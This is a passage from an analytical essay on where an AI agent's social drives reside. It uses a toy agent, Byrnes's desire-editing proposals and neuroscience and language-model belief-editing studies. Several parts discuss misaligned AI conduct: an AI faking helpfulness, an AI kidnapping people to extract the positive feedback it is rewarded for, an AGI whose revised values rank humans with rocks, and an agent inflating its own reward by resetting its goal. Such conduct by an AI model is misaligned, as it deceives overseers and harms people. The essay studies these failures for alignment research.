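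The plan is to deliberately create a desire of this kind in a machine. Programmers would first let the AI learn until it had the concept they wanted. Byrnes's example is "human flourishing", a concept an AI would need to understand what people mean by the phrase. The programmers would then look for the neurons that represent the concept, perhaps by showing the AI videos and recording which neurons become active when somebody says the words.

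Those neurons might represent something else, such as a person saying "human flourishing" in a video. So the programmers would also have to study when else the neurons fire and what they connect to. Once satisfied, they would set the concept's score very high and perhaps set every other score to 0.

The last step could make the AI incompetent. If it cares only about flourishing, it might not recharge its battery. An agent that could foresee everything would recharge as a means to an end, but a real one probably needs to find useful steps attractive in themselves. Byrnes suggests letting the old scores fade gradually while the learning algorithm gives new value to whatever serves the new goal.

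He chose flourishing partly because it is easier to find than a concept like "I am being helpful". Without very good tools for reading the AI's thoughts, the programmers would have to find the helpfulness concept by catching the AI being sincerely helpful, and an AI that was only pretending would behave the same way. The concept of relief would be easier for an editor to find, because plenty of videos show relieved people.

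Herd suggests a quicker method, in which someone would prompt the AI to think about helping people get what they want, then press a "set value to max" button that strengthened the connections to the critic from every active concept. Nobody would have to search for the concept, but the method relies on the AI thinking about the right thing when the button is pressed. If it is also thinking about the person giving the prompt, it might become very fond of that person. Herd says that programmers would still have to choose what the AI should value and get it to think of that concept, and worries that its values might shift once they no longer controlled it.

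In the small agent, the procedure needs only one step. An editor who wants to remove sympathy finds the concept "a person is relieved" and changes its value from 1.0 to 0. The next time the agent sees a lost stranger, the comparison is

score of helping = 1 × 0 = 0

score of working = 0.6

so the agent keeps working. It stops helping immediately and has no need to learn anything first. The reward code is the same as before and would still pay 1 if the stranger were relieved. The world model is also unchanged, so the agent still predicts, correctly, that giving directions would bring relief. It just has no interest in doing so, like somebody who has only read about cocaine. Any new value below 0.6 would have the same effect on this choice. Setting the sympathy weight in the reward code to 0 had the opposite result. Whether the value would stay at 0 is a separate matter, since the reward code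 is still there to teach it back.

In *My AGI safety research* (December 2025), Byrnes expresses serious doubts about planting desires this way. He compares it with his other main idea, giving the AI a reward function modelled on human social instincts and letting its desires grow from that, and thinks both have severe problems that may be unsolvable. His main objection to editing desires is that it fits badly with an AI that keeps learning, runs into unfamiliar situations and has to stretch its concepts to cover them. He is also unnerved that the result would be unlike any agent that has ever existed, so there would be no earlier case to learn from.

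His biggest worry about the reward function is that human social instincts may have good effects only in an agent that runs at human speed and lives in a human society where no one has too much power. So his doubts about editing desires aren't an argument for editing reward code.

Byrnes now thinks of the two plans as points on a spectrum. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, which he published in August 2025, explains that if reward keeps shaping the agent's desires, they can come to match the reward function's mistakes. An AI rewarded for positive feedback from people, for example, might kidnap them and force them to give it. Programmers therefore have a reason to let the learned values differ somewhat from the reward code. But if they stop the shaping early, the agent is left with whatever desires it has at that point, including any that the editor got wrong.

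### Reversing the charge of a memory in mice

Neuroscientists have made a comparable change in mice. In *Bidirectional switch of the valence associated with a hippocampal contextual memory engram*, Redondo, Kim and colleagues (2014) made a frightening memory attractive in some mice and an attractive memory frightening in others. An *engram* is the group of cells that stores a memory.

The team used genetically modified male mice and a virus to make neurons that were active during a particular experience produce a light-sensitive protein. An antibiotic in the food blocked this labelling, so the researchers chose the experience by taking the mice off the antibiotic for a couple of days. In some mice they labelled cells in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus that encodes information about the surroundings, and in others cells in the basolateral amygdala, which is active in both good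 and bad experiences.

On the third day, some mice received four foot shocks in a chamber and others spent two hours with a female. Two days later, the researchers put the mice in a box where blue light switched on the labelled cells whenever a mouse entered one end. Mice with a labelled memory of the shocks avoided that end, and mice with a labelled memory of the female spent more time there than controls. Both effects occurred whichever of the two brain areas contained the labelled cells.

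On the seventh day, the researchers switched on the cells from the shock memory while each mouse spent 12 minutes with two females. Two days later, the 16 mice with labelled cells in the dentate gyrus were attracted to the end with the light, compared with controls. A control group that got the light without the females showed no such change. In a separate test, 12 mice avoided the light less than they had before. In the opposite experiment, 17 mice that had liked the light came to avoid it after the researchers paired it with shocks. Both reversals were statistically significant at the 5% level, though the change from good to bad was only narrowly so.

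The change also carried over to the chamber where the mice had been shocked. When the researchers put the 27 mice with a reversed shock memory back in it for the first time, the mice froze less than they had on the day of the shocks and spent more time sniffing than any other group.

Redondo and colleagues couldn't reverse the memory through the amygdala. They put mice with labelled amygdala cells through the same procedures, 19 in one direction and 30 in the other, but the light's emotional effect didn't change. Once back in the original chamber, mice from the shock version froze even more than they had on the day of the shocks. The researchers suggest that each amygdala cell is wired to produce either fear or attraction, while a cell in the dentate gyrus can take part in both.

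In a further test, switching on the labelled cells in the dentate gyrus before the reversal tended to activate the amygdala cells from the original experience. After the reversal, it activated fewer of them, though still more than expected by chance. About as many amygdala cells were active in total, so the memory had probably become connected to a different set.

This looks much like keeping a concept and changing its score. The cells that store the situation stay the same, but their connection to the cells that mark it as good or bad changes. Herd's version of the critic fits this well because it includes the amygdala, although Byrnes puts the value function mainly in the striatum. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* (2026), a review, cites later evidence that the hippocampus encodes what a thing is and other areas work out whether it is good. In another part of the hippocampus,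 the cells that represented a stimulus stayed the same even after researchers reversed its emotional charge. But the division may not be so clean, since *Hippocampal cells segregate positive and negative engrams* (Shpokayte, McKissick and colleagues, 2022) found that the hippocampus itself keeps good and bad memories apart to some extent.

The researchers also did less than Byrnes's plan would require. They reactivated a memory during a real reward or shock and let the mice's own learning change its value, rather than writing a new value directly into their brains. This is closer to choosing where credit is assigned than to setting a number to 0. The memory was also of a single experience, not a general concept such as another mouse's distress. Still, the experiment shows that researchers can change the emotional charge of a particular memory while leaving most of it intact, which is an assumption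 behind the procedure for editing desires.

### When many scores share the work

A person's kindness is surely more than one number, as shard theory implies by treating a shard as a collection of influences that depend on the situation. If the value of helping is spread over many concepts, an editor who finds one of them may find only a small part of the social drive.

A variant of the small agent shows the difficulty. Suppose that helping still scores 1.0, but the value comes from three concepts, each of which the thought contains in amount 1. Relief has a value of 0.35, a stranger's thanks also has 0.35, and being kind has 0.30. The editor sets relief to 0, and the score becomes

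score of helping = 0 + 0.35 + 0.30 = 0.65

This is still more than 0.6, so the agent gives the stranger directions as usual. The edit changes what the agent does when a stranger looks likely to leave without saying thank you. Before the edit, helping that person would have scored 0.65, from relief and kindness, and the agent would have stopped to help. Now it scores 0.30 and the agent ignores them. An editor who saw only the agent's ordinary behaviour might think that the edit had failed, because the agent still gives directions in the ordinary case when any one of the three values is set to 0. It stops doing so when any two are set to 0.

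The way the agent learns may limit how far value spreads between concepts. Byrnes describes credit assignment as "finders keepers". Once one concept predicts a reward accurately, no prediction error remains to learn from, so other concepts that accompany the reward gain no value. If relief already predicts the full reward of 1.0 when the agent first notices that people say thank you, thanks will gain no value.

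This makes it more likely that a single score accounts for most of the agent's helping, but the editor still has to find out which one. An agent that noticed the thanks before the relief could end up with 1.0 on thanks and 0 on relief. It would have the same reward code as an agent that helps because of its relief score, and it would help the same people most of the time. Setting relief to 0 would stop the second agent from helping but would not affect the first.

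Value also passes from goals to the steps that serve them. If carrying a map has often let the agent help people, the map will have gained some value of its own, though Byrnes expects less than the goal has. After the editor sets relief to 0, the agent might keep carrying a map for a while with no interest in showing it to anyone.

The objection shows that a social drive isn't a single score, but not that the drive lies outside the learned values. If a drive is spread over many scores, removing one is harder than adding one. Someone who wants to add a desire can follow Byrnes's suggestion and set every other score to 0 without knowing what those scores were for. That doesn't help an editor who wants to remove sympathy and leave the rest of the agent unchanged.

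## The view that social drives depend on learned concepts

The value function's score for a concept affects behaviour only when the world model includes that concept in a thought. An agent could have a rule that rewards relief, and place a high value on the idea of a relieved person, but still walk past a lost stranger because it doesn't think of the stranger as a person. Some researchers take such cases as a reason to look for values in the concepts. On this view, what it means for an agent to care about people depends on its concept of a person, so changing the concept changes the drive.

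The small agent shows how this could happen. Until now, its thought of helping a stranger has contained "a person is relieved" in amount 1. Suppose an edit to the world model leaves the agent counting a stranger as a person only to degree 0.2. The scores become

score of helping a stranger = 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.2

score of working = 0.6

so the agent keeps working. It still counts a colleague as a person to degree 1, so helping a colleague scores 1.0 and the agent stops work to do it. The reward code still pays 1 when a person is relieved, and the value of relief is still 1.0. If somebody asked the agent whether it cared about people, it could truthfully say yes, and an engineer who inspected its value function would find nothing wrong. The engineer would have to ask whom the agent counted as a person, or watch it with a stranger.

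### What values refer to

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, gave the general argument in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). People care about the happiness of others they will never meet, so their values can't be only about what they see. Their values also can't depend on a complete physical description of the world, since people had values long before anyone knew about quantum fields. Wentworth concludes that values are about things people infer, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. Statisticians call these *latent variables*, quantities in a model that nobody observes directly.

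A latent variable in someone's model may not correspond to anything in the world. Somebody who cares about the happiness of ghosts wants ghosts to be happy, and wouldn't be satisfied with just believing that they were. But if there are no ghosts, an AI that tried to help this person would have nothing to make happy. Wentworth's problem is to work out which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in someone's model, and what "correspond" should mean. Some concepts, such as trees, seem safe from this problem, because even an alien with a very different model of the world could notice that examining one tree tells you something about other trees.

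Wentworth shows the difficulty using an idealised person who has a causal model of the world and always picks the action with the best expected result. If a helpful AI relies on the person's model, it may predict badly, because the model may be wrong. If it relies on its own better model, that model may not contain the things the person cares about. Neither asking the person to rank pictures of possible worlds nor watching what they do solves this. People would rank a world low if they noticed mass graves in the news, so the AI might learn that they prefer genocides that nobody reports. And the AI can't learn from people's choices how much they value the happiness of those whom the choices can't affect.

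Wentworth was writing about an AI that learns a human's values, but the argument also applies to an agent that edits itself. The small agent's value of 1.0 is attached to a variable in its world model. Which creatures the agent ends up helping depends on how that variable connects to the world, and an edit can change the connection without changing the value. The drive also depends on the value, since an agent with an excellent concept of a person and a value of 0 for their relief wouldn't help anybody.

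### When an agent rebuilds its concepts

An agent's concepts can also change through learning. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes the problem this can create for the agent's goals. An ontology here is the set of states or objects that an agent uses to model its environment. De Blanc imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts quantum physics, its new model may not refer to atoms, in which case its goal is no longer well defined.

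De Blanc proposes translating the goal by translating the states. For each state in the new model, the agent works out a probability that it corresponds to each state in the old one. Then

value of a new state = sum over old states of (probability of correspondence × value of the old state)

To find the probabilities, a program searches for the pair of translations, one in each direction, that minimizes the total mismatch between the two models' predictions. It translates a state from the new model into the old one, uses the old model to predict what an action would do, translates the result back and compares it with the new model's prediction. It does the same in the opposite direction, and also compares the models' predictions of what the agent will see. It measures the mismatches with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates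 another.

De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers the corridor has five places. The best of ten searches matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, the new second place to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. It matched the new middle place to the old second with probability 0.503 and to the old third with probability 0.496. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as one would hope.

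That goal was easy to translate, probably because the agent can see when it has reached the end. If it had wanted to stand in the old third place instead, the same probabilities would give the new fourth place a value of 1 and the middle place a value of 0.496. The old goal was either met or not met, and it doesn't determine whether the middle place should count for about half. The small agent's stranger, who counts as a person to degree 0.2, is a similar case.

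The method is far from able to translate "a person is relieved". De Blanc calls it ad hoc, and it works only for models with a finite number of states, and only if the agent's sensors and movements stay the same. It is also too slow for large models. De Blanc mentions an easier solution, defining the goal in terms of the agent's own inputs, which don't change when its theories do. He rejects it because a reward signal is only a proxy for what the designers want to happen in the world, and the agent may try to manipulate the signal.

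Byrnes's example of an ontological crisis, or *ontological shift*, is a religious person who wants to get into heaven, loses their faith and finds that the goal no longer makes sense. The tenth post of his series, *The technical alignment problem*, gives two examples for machines. In one of them, an AGI wants to do what its human supervisor wants, and at first thinks of the supervisor as a single rational agent. Later it learns that people have contradictory wishes that change with the situation, and that their brains are made of neurons. It may still want to do what the supervisor wants, but it's no longer obvious what that is.

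The second AGI has been scrupulously helpful for seven years, and people have trusted it with more and more autonomy. Then it reads a philosophy book and converts to panpsychism, the view that everything has a mind. After adapting its old values to this new belief, it no longer values human lives above those of rocks. This could happen even if it values people as much as before. In the small agent's terms, if each of the world's many rocks now counts as a person to degree 1, saving a rock scores as high as saving a person.

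Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* suggests that when an agent replaces a confused concept with new ones, the new concepts might start with a neutral value, leaving the agent indifferent to whatever they cover. People can keep thinking about an unfamiliar situation and notice how each version of it makes them feel. Byrnes thinks this makes a concept such as "human flourishing" seem more stable than it is. When people ask whether some strange future would count as flourishing, they are partly asking whether it seems good to them, which draws on their innate reactions. An AGI without similar drives would have only the concept to judge by.

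This is a reason to doubt that concepts alone keep human social drives stable. But people may not be especially good at extending their values either. Beren Millidge pointed out in reply to Byrnes that modern morality would probably look bad to an ancient Egyptian, since we fail to worship Ra. Byrnes expects the failures in an AGI to be blatant, but admits that this is more a feeling than a crisp argument.

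### Who counts as a person

Psychologists call the set of beings whose welfare someone cares about their *moral circle*, and it differs from person to person. Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* lists the wrong moral circle as one way that an AGI with human-like drives could fail. It might care as little about people as most people care about bacteria, or it might spend resources on teddy bears when it could have used them to help somebody. Byrnes thinks the circle can change. Someone who sees bees as little automatons may begin to care about them after reading a blog post or finding that their friends have started to care.

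*People Who Identify with All of Humanity Make Less of a Moral Distinction Between Close and Distant People* describes four studies of moral circles in Chinese participants. Concern was highest for family and close friends, followed by fellow citizens, then foreigners and stigmatised groups, and was lowest for people such as murderers. The participants presumably knew that murderers were people, so low concern for someone needn't mean a narrow concept of a person, even though this ordering looks like the small agent's scale from 1 down to 0.

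The same doubt applies to dehumanization, the best-known human example of a concept that stops concern. According to Byrnes in *Social drives 1*, dehumanization can happen when someone pays attention to a person's deformities instead of their face, or thinks of the person as a machine without feelings, and sympathy reward then doesn't occur.

Landry, Orr and Mere (2022), in *Dehumanization and mass violence*, studied how Nazi propaganda described Jews. They collected passages about Jews from 140 pieces published from 1927 to 1945 and counted words for feeling, such as "hurt" and "enjoy", and words for thinking and planning. Words for feeling became less common in the years before July 1941, which the researchers take as the start of the Holocaust, while words for planning stayed roughly constant. After that date, words for planning became more common. The first trend fits the idea that killing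 gets easier when people stop thinking of the victims as able to suffer. The second fits less well, since the propaganda increasingly portrayed Jews as cunning enemies with minds of their own.

Only 58 of the 210 months had enough text to analyse, and most of the gaps come before 1941, the period that matters for the first trend. The direction of cause is also uncertain. *Does feeling collective responsibility for intergroup harm lead to infrahumanization?* cites the sociologist Luft's argument that dehumanizing language sometimes develops after violence has begun, to justify it and ease the killers' guilt.

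*Reduced helping intentions are better explained by the attribution of antisocial emotions* (Enock and Over, 2022) challenges the idea more directly. An influential theory holds that people help outsiders less because they see them as having fewer of the emotions that only humans have, such as remorse. Enock and Over first reproduced the pattern this theory predicts. They asked 200 right-wing British Christians to rate how strongly one group, either Christians or Muslims, felt each of twelve emotions, and then how likely they were to donate to a food bank for that group. The average likelihood was 66 out of 100 for Christians and 49 for Muslims, and participants who attributed more uniquely human emotion to a group were more willing to help it.

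But the human emotions on such lists also tend to be kind. Enock and Over separated the two properties in three further studies. Participants were more willing to help people described as feeling kind emotions and less willing to help people described as feeling unkind ones, whether or not animals share those emotions. *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions* describes six studies with a similar result for how harshly people want to punish criminals. All of these studies measured what people say they would do, which may differ from what they do.

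The small agent can reproduce both explanations. If the agent counts the stranger as a person to degree 0.2, helping scores 0.2. If it counts the stranger fully but also thinks of them as hostile, and "hostile" has a value of −0.8, then

score of helping = 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2

and the agent behaves in the same way. Enock and Over's results favour the second explanation. They count against the claim that the boundary of "person" does most of the work in people, but not against the broader claim that learned beliefs do, because thinking of someone as hostile is also a belief in the world model.

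The boundary between people and objects may matter more for some kinds of harm than for others. In five experiments, Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017) found that dehumanizing victims made people more willing to harm them as a means to some other end, but not for moral reasons. FORRT, which tracks replications, lists one success from 2024. The difference makes sense if moral punishment requires a victim who can deserve it and feel it. An AGI that saw people as objects would probably be dangerous because it would treat them as obstacles or materials for other ends.

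### Morality learned from culture

Byrnes traces moral feeling to innate drives, while Millidge gives the world model a much larger role. In *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), Millidge argues that people learn values such as justice mainly by learning to predict what others say and do, much as a language model learns from text. People talk about right and wrong constantly, so a child's world model soon contains clear concepts of both. Reward attaches to these concepts later, partly because parents and peers approve of good behaviour.

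Millidge also suggests how changes in the world model can change what someone wants while the learned scores stay the same. The value function gives similar concepts similar values. If people keep hearing two ideas mentioned together, their concepts of them become more similar, and approval of one spreads to the other even if the two are logically unrelated. Millidge thinks most propaganda works this way, and that this is why people's opinions on unrelated political questions are correlated.

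Somebody could repeat slogans that link recycling with relieved people to the small agent, until its thought of recycling contained "a person is relieved" in amount 0.7. Recycling would then score 0.7, and the agent would stop work to recycle, although its value for relief would still be 1.0.

Some behaviour wouldn't change as soon as the concepts did. Millidge thinks people store values partly as habits of thought, which often persist after the concepts behind them have changed. Someone who has given up an ideology may still judge arguments by who made them.

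In a comment on *Perils*, Millidge argues from history that innate social instincts aren't enough. For most of history, almost nobody objected to slavery, though many people saw slaves suffer every day. Hardly anyone before the eighteenth century held anything like utilitarianism, the idea that everyone's welfare counts equally, yet some people now feel its demands strongly. Millidge thinks these people worked the idea out or read about it, and that it then passed from the world model into the value function.

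Byrnes replied that people's innate drives make them want to absorb culture, especially the habits of people they regard as high-status, and that they don't absorb it just by predicting it. He also thinks every successful moral movement appeals to some innate feeling, such as compassion, spite or righteous indignation, whereas nobody campaigns about whether trees should have an even number of leaves. On this view, the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible, extends ordinary compassion.

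The two positions are closer than they look, since Millidge agrees that reward has to attach to a moral concept before anyone feels it. Knowing a moral code isn't enough to motivate people to follow it. Byrnes's tenth post borrows a thought experiment from the writer Scott Alexander, in which aliens prove that they created us and meant us to eat our children. We would understand their intention and refuse. It's harder to say how far culture can take people from where their drives would otherwise have led them. Byrnes cites evidence that identical twins raised apart have about as similar personalities as those raised together, which suggests that upbringing matters less than most parents think. But this holds within a country, and Byrnes accepts that if Nelson Mandela had had an identical twin who lived among the Yanomami, an Amazonian people, the twin would probably have had quite different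 goals.

That concession still allows the world model a large role. Two people with the same reward code could want very different things for others because they grew up with different concepts. An editor might also be able to change an agent's social behaviour considerably by choosing what the agent reads, provided the agent has some drive that makes it care what other people think.

### Changing a boundary and changing a prediction

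An edit to the world model can change what a concept covers, or it can change what the agent expects to happen. Byrnes gives the example of learning that the capital of Uganda is Kampala, which leaves your desires as they were but could still affect a decision, such as which flight to book. In the small agent, the amount of relief in the thought of helping is the product of two numbers:

amount = degree to which the stranger counts as a person × probability that helping brings relief

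Both start at 1. An editor could reduce the first to 0.2, so that strangers hardly count as people, or the second to 0.2, so that the agent thinks its directions rarely help. Either way, the amount and the score are both 0.2, and the agent ignores the stranger.

The two agents differ when there is another way to help. Suppose the agent could phone the stranger's friend, who would certainly pick them up. For the agent that doubts its directions, the relief from the call is 1 × 1, so the call scores 1.0 and the agent makes it. For the agent that doesn't see the stranger as a person, the call scores 0.2 × 1 × 1.0 = 0.2, as would any other way of helping.

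Experience also corrects the two edits differently. Suppose the agent sees a passer-by give a stranger directions and the stranger smile with relief. If it expected the directions to fail, its world model will learn from the error, but if it merely doesn't count strangers as people, it may have expected the smile all along and have no error to learn from. Learning to predict might still push its concept of people to include strangers, since they resemble colleagues in most respects and a concept covering both probably predicts more than one that separates them. But training a world model only to predict puts no particular pressure on which concept the value function rewards. So changing the concept's boundary is probably the more dangerous edit, and the harder one to notice.

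Researchers have tried editing beliefs directly in language models. These models lack the kind of separate value function Byrnes describes, but experiments on them can test whether the rest of a model adjusts when an editor changes one belief. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues altered the weights of a single layer so that a model would complete sentences as though the Eiffel Tower were in Rome.

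Changing one fact should also change the facts that follow from it. If Jack Depp is the son of Johnny Depp, he is also the brother of Lily-Rose Depp. Cohen, Biran and colleagues tested this with about 5,000 edits in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) and found that the leading methods didn't change the related facts consistently. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. An agent edited with these methods might ignore strangers who asked for directions but still rush to help one who had fallen over, because the edit hadn't changed its other beliefs about strangers.

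Later work had more success by changing the documents a model is trained on. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, editing weights, and training on many artificial documents that treated a false claim as true. It tested whether the model used the claim in estimates several logical steps away, whether it maintained the claim when challenged, and whether its internal activity resembled its activity for genuine knowledge. Prompting and weight editing produced shallow beliefs. Training on documents often produced beliefs that resembled genuine knowledge on these tests, but claims that contradicted basic facts about the world remained fragile and produced internal activity different from that of genuine knowledge.

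This is roughly what Millidge's account of propaganda would predict, since the method that worked was repeated exposure in many contexts. It also suggests that "strangers aren't people" would be hard to plant as a factual claim, because it conflicts with so much else an agent knows. Gradually changing what the agent associates with strangers might be easier, but the experiments with false facts didn't test that.

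### False memories in mice

Neuroscientists have planted something like a false belief in mice. In *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus* (2013), Ramirez, Liu and colleagues put mice in a harmless chamber and labelled the cells in the dentate gyrus that were active there. Then they gave the mice foot shocks in a different chamber while reactivating the labelled cells with blue light. When the mice returned to the first chamber, they froze more than controls did, although nothing bad had happened to them there. They didn't freeze more than controls in an unfamiliar chamber, so they hadn't simply become more fearful.

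The title suggests that the mice's world model changed, so that they believed they had received shocks in the first chamber. But we would also expect the mice to freeze if they had come to dislike the chamber without any belief about what happened there. The procedure supports this second reading, since nearly the same procedure made an attractive memory frightening in an experiment a year later. In the small agent's terms, the mice could have learned a lower score for the chamber or a higher probability of shocks in it.

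A further experiment could separate the two. If the mice specifically expect a shock, making shocks less unpleasant to them elsewhere should also make them less afraid of the first chamber. If the chamber itself has acquired a bad score, the fear should remain. Without such a test, the 2013 result counts at most as an edited prediction. It isn't a changed boundary, because the cells that represented the first chamber still represented it, and the mice could still tell it apart from the others.

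## The view that the three parts cannot be separated

The views described so far disagree about which part of an agent holds its social drives, but they all assume that the agent has three separate parts. Some researchers would reject that assumption. If the parts cannot be separated, nobody can edit just one of them, and it makes little sense to ask which one contains sympathy. The doubts come from AI alignment, neuroscience and the way engineers have built learning systems.

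### One learned structure or two

Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to learn its beliefs and desires as two separate structures with many connections between them. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he reports that John Wentworth, who posed the pointers problem, expects one bigger structure that implicitly contains both. Neither thinks the result will be easy to read. They disagree about how much of the design programmers will write by hand. Byrnes thinks the split between beliefs and desires will be in the source code, while Wentworth thinks the split, if there is one, will emerge during training.

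So far, the small agent has kept the amount of relief in a thought separate from the value of relief, so changing the value left its predictions alone. Suppose instead that a single connection, of strength 1, links giving directions to a relieved stranger, and the agent uses it both to predict what will happen and to decide what to do. An editor who wants to remove sympathy weakens the connection to 0.2. Helping now scores 0.2 against 0.6 for work, so the agent ignores the stranger, as intended. But the agent also now believes that directions relieve people only a fifth of the time, so it will give a wrong answer if a colleague asks whether it's worth stopping to help. Each time it sees directions work, learning to predict will also strengthen the connection, making the agent more willing to help again.

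An editor couldn't change the values of an agent like this by changing a list of scores. Wentworth's 2022 plan, *Just Retarget the Search*, relies on training to produce a general search process inside the network, with something that serves as its target. The editor would find that target and replace it with a better one, much as someone following Byrnes's plan for planting desires would find a concept and raise its score. If training doesn't produce a search process with such a target, the editor could only train the whole network further and check what else had changed.

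Byrnes expects two structures because he thinks the brain runs two learning algorithms, one that corrects the world model whenever the senses contradict it and one that corrects desires according to reward. Keeping the structures separate would also be useful, because Byrnes would like to pause the learning of desires in some situations but thinks an AGI that stopped learning about the world couldn't get anything important done. With one structure and one learning process, an engineer couldn't pause only the learning of desires unless they could tell which changes affected desires and which affected the world model.

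Language models are the best existing example of a single structure. In their first stage of training, they learn to predict the next piece of text, and they act by writing the text they predict. Byrnes points out in *Foom & Doom 2* that this turns an observation directly into a behaviour, which he thinks doesn't happen in people. If you see someone queue for ice cream, you learn that queuing leads to ice cream, but unless you have some innate urge to fit in, you'll join the queue only if you already like ice cream. Byrnes predicts two structures only for a machine that gets its desires from reward, so he and Wentworth could each be right about different machines.

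### Preferences written as expectations

Active inference, a theory of the brain that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators developed, treats both what an agent expects and what it wants as probabilities, whereas most theories of decision-making treat them as different kinds of thing. In the theory's usual example, an animal in some sense expects its body temperature to be about 37 degrees, and it shivers or finds shade to make the expectation come true. The model of the world already includes what the animal wants, so the theory needs no separate reward code.

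*Active inference* (2019) gives the simplest form of the rule:

P(o) = σ(U(o))

Here *o* is an outcome and U(o) is its utility, which is roughly its reward. The softmax function σ raises *e* to the power of each utility and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1. P(o) is the agent's "prior preference", or how strongly it expects that outcome. The agent then looks for plans whose predicted outcomes match its preferences.

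In the small agent, relief has a utility of 1.0 and progress on the task has 0.6. Since *e* to the power 1.0 is 2.72 and *e* to the power 0.6 is 1.82, the agent's preferences are

P(relief) = 2.72 / (2.72 + 1.82) = 0.60

P(progress) = 1.82 / (2.72 + 1.82) = 0.40

Active inference scores plans by their *expected free energy*, and lower is better. One part of this, called risk, is the divergence between the outcomes the agent predicts and those it prefers. The other part, ambiguity, is how uncertain the agent would be about what it will see even if it knew the cause. If there is no ambiguity and the agent is sure what each plan leads to, the formula reduces to

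cost of a plan = −ln P(its outcome)

so helping costs 0.51 and working costs 0.91. The agent helps the stranger. The gap of 0.4 between the two costs is also the gap between the original utilities of 1.0 and 0.6, because the logarithm undoes the exponential.

Active inference threatens the division between the three parts less than it first appears to. *Active inference* calls the contrast with reward "in one sense" false, since a reward function can be read as the logarithm of a preference and vice versa. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) notes that some researchers build active inference agents by reusing reward functions from ordinary reinforcement learning tasks. Preferences can also be stored separately in the program. *Realising Active Inference in Variational Message Passing* (2021) works through an example with an agent called Bob, whose preferences over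 future outcomes are a list of numbers called C. Someone could change what Bob wants by rewriting C, without changing his beliefs about how one thing leads to another.

The two kinds of agent still behave differently, because matching a set of probabilities is not the same as maximising reward. Suppose a plan ends in relief with probability 0.6 and in progress on the task otherwise. This gamble matches the small agent's preferences almost exactly, so its cost is close to 0, and an active inference agent would choose it over certain relief, which has a cost of 0.51. A reward-maximising agent would choose certain relief, because its reward is 1.0 and the gamble's expected reward is 0.84.

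The difference also affects how an editor would remove a drive. Suppose the agent has a preference about whether the stranger ends up relieved or still lost, and an editor gives the two outcomes equal utility. In a reward function, that would make the agent indifferent. Here it gives each outcome a preferred probability of 0.5, so a plan certain to lead to either one gets a penalty of 0.69, while a plan that makes them equally likely gets none. The agent would therefore prefer uncertainty about the stranger's fate. To make it indifferent, the editor has to delete the preference. In the framework of *Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference* (2022), having no preference about something amounts to liking whatever the agent predicts will happen.

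Agents that learn their preferences are a harder case. *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (2021) gives formulas for agents that learn which outcomes and which hidden states of the world to prefer. The preferences are still defined as what the agent expects its plans to bring about. An editor could find the numbers that encode these preferences, but the agent would have learned them from experience, so they would be closer to a value function than to reward code. Such an agent might have nothing that corresponds to an innate drive for sympathy.

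### Goals that decide what is rewarding

People often work very hard at things whose only obvious reward is finishing them, like climbing a mountain or solving a puzzle. In *Where does value come from?* (2019), Juechems and Summerfield used this to question where reward comes from. In a video game, a program counts the points, but nature has no such program. An animal receives only sensations, such as the taste of an apple, and has to work out their value itself. Juechems and Summerfield call this the "reward paradox".

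Their answer builds on an old idea about hunger and thirst. An animal keeps track of its current state and of a desired state, or setpoint, and reward is whatever brings it closer:

reward = distance from the setpoint before − distance after

For a thirsty monkey in a laboratory, progress toward its hydration setpoint amounts to how much water it receives, so experimenters can treat the water itself as the reward. The two start to differ as the monkey nears its setpoint, but by then the experimenter has usually ended the session. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people also learn new setpoints for things like financial stability, moral worth and professional status.

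If this view is right, an agent could change its own reward signal by changing its goal. Suppose the small agent's goal is to help one person today. Helping the first stranger reduces its distance to the goal from 1 to 0 and earns a reward of 1. Helping a second takes it past the goal, and on a strict reading of the formula the reward is −1. But if the agent raises its goal to three people before helping the second, the second and third each earn 1, even though the formula hasn't changed.

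The best recent evidence that goals work this way comes from *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2026). In the first experiment, 54 students learned by trial and error which of three keys went with each of six pictures. In some blocks, the right key brought up the message "+1" and a wrong key brought up "+0". In others, students saw one of two abstract fractal images, which had just been labelled on screen as the goal and the nongoal. The right key produced the goal image and a wrong key produced the nongoal image.

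The students learned from the fractals, although no inborn circuit could have rewarded those particular images. But they learned less well than from points, even in the easiest blocks, which had the same goal image throughout. The effect was modest, at 0.41 standard deviations. Learning got steadily worse as the number of goal images in a block rose from one to four. The students identified the goal images about as accurately as points, so they weren't simply forgetting which image was the goal.

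A second experiment, with 51 students, used simple shapes as the goal images. The students learned better when a single feature distinguished the goals, for instance when they were all filled in, than when they had to consider colour, shape and filling together. Molinaro and Collins think people begin by holding a goal in working memory, which takes effort, and with practice reduce it to a simple rule that they apply automatically. Another group, who saw the same goal images throughout the task, eventually learned from them about as efficiently as from points, and came to prefer images they had felt neutral about.

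Molinaro and Collins also closely replicated an earlier study by McDougle and colleagues, in which the goal image changed on every trial. They cite that study as evidence that such goals engage the brain's deep reward circuits. These findings seem to count against the three-part division, because they suggest that people can create new reward rules for themselves within an hour, and that these rules come to run automatically, as innate ones do.

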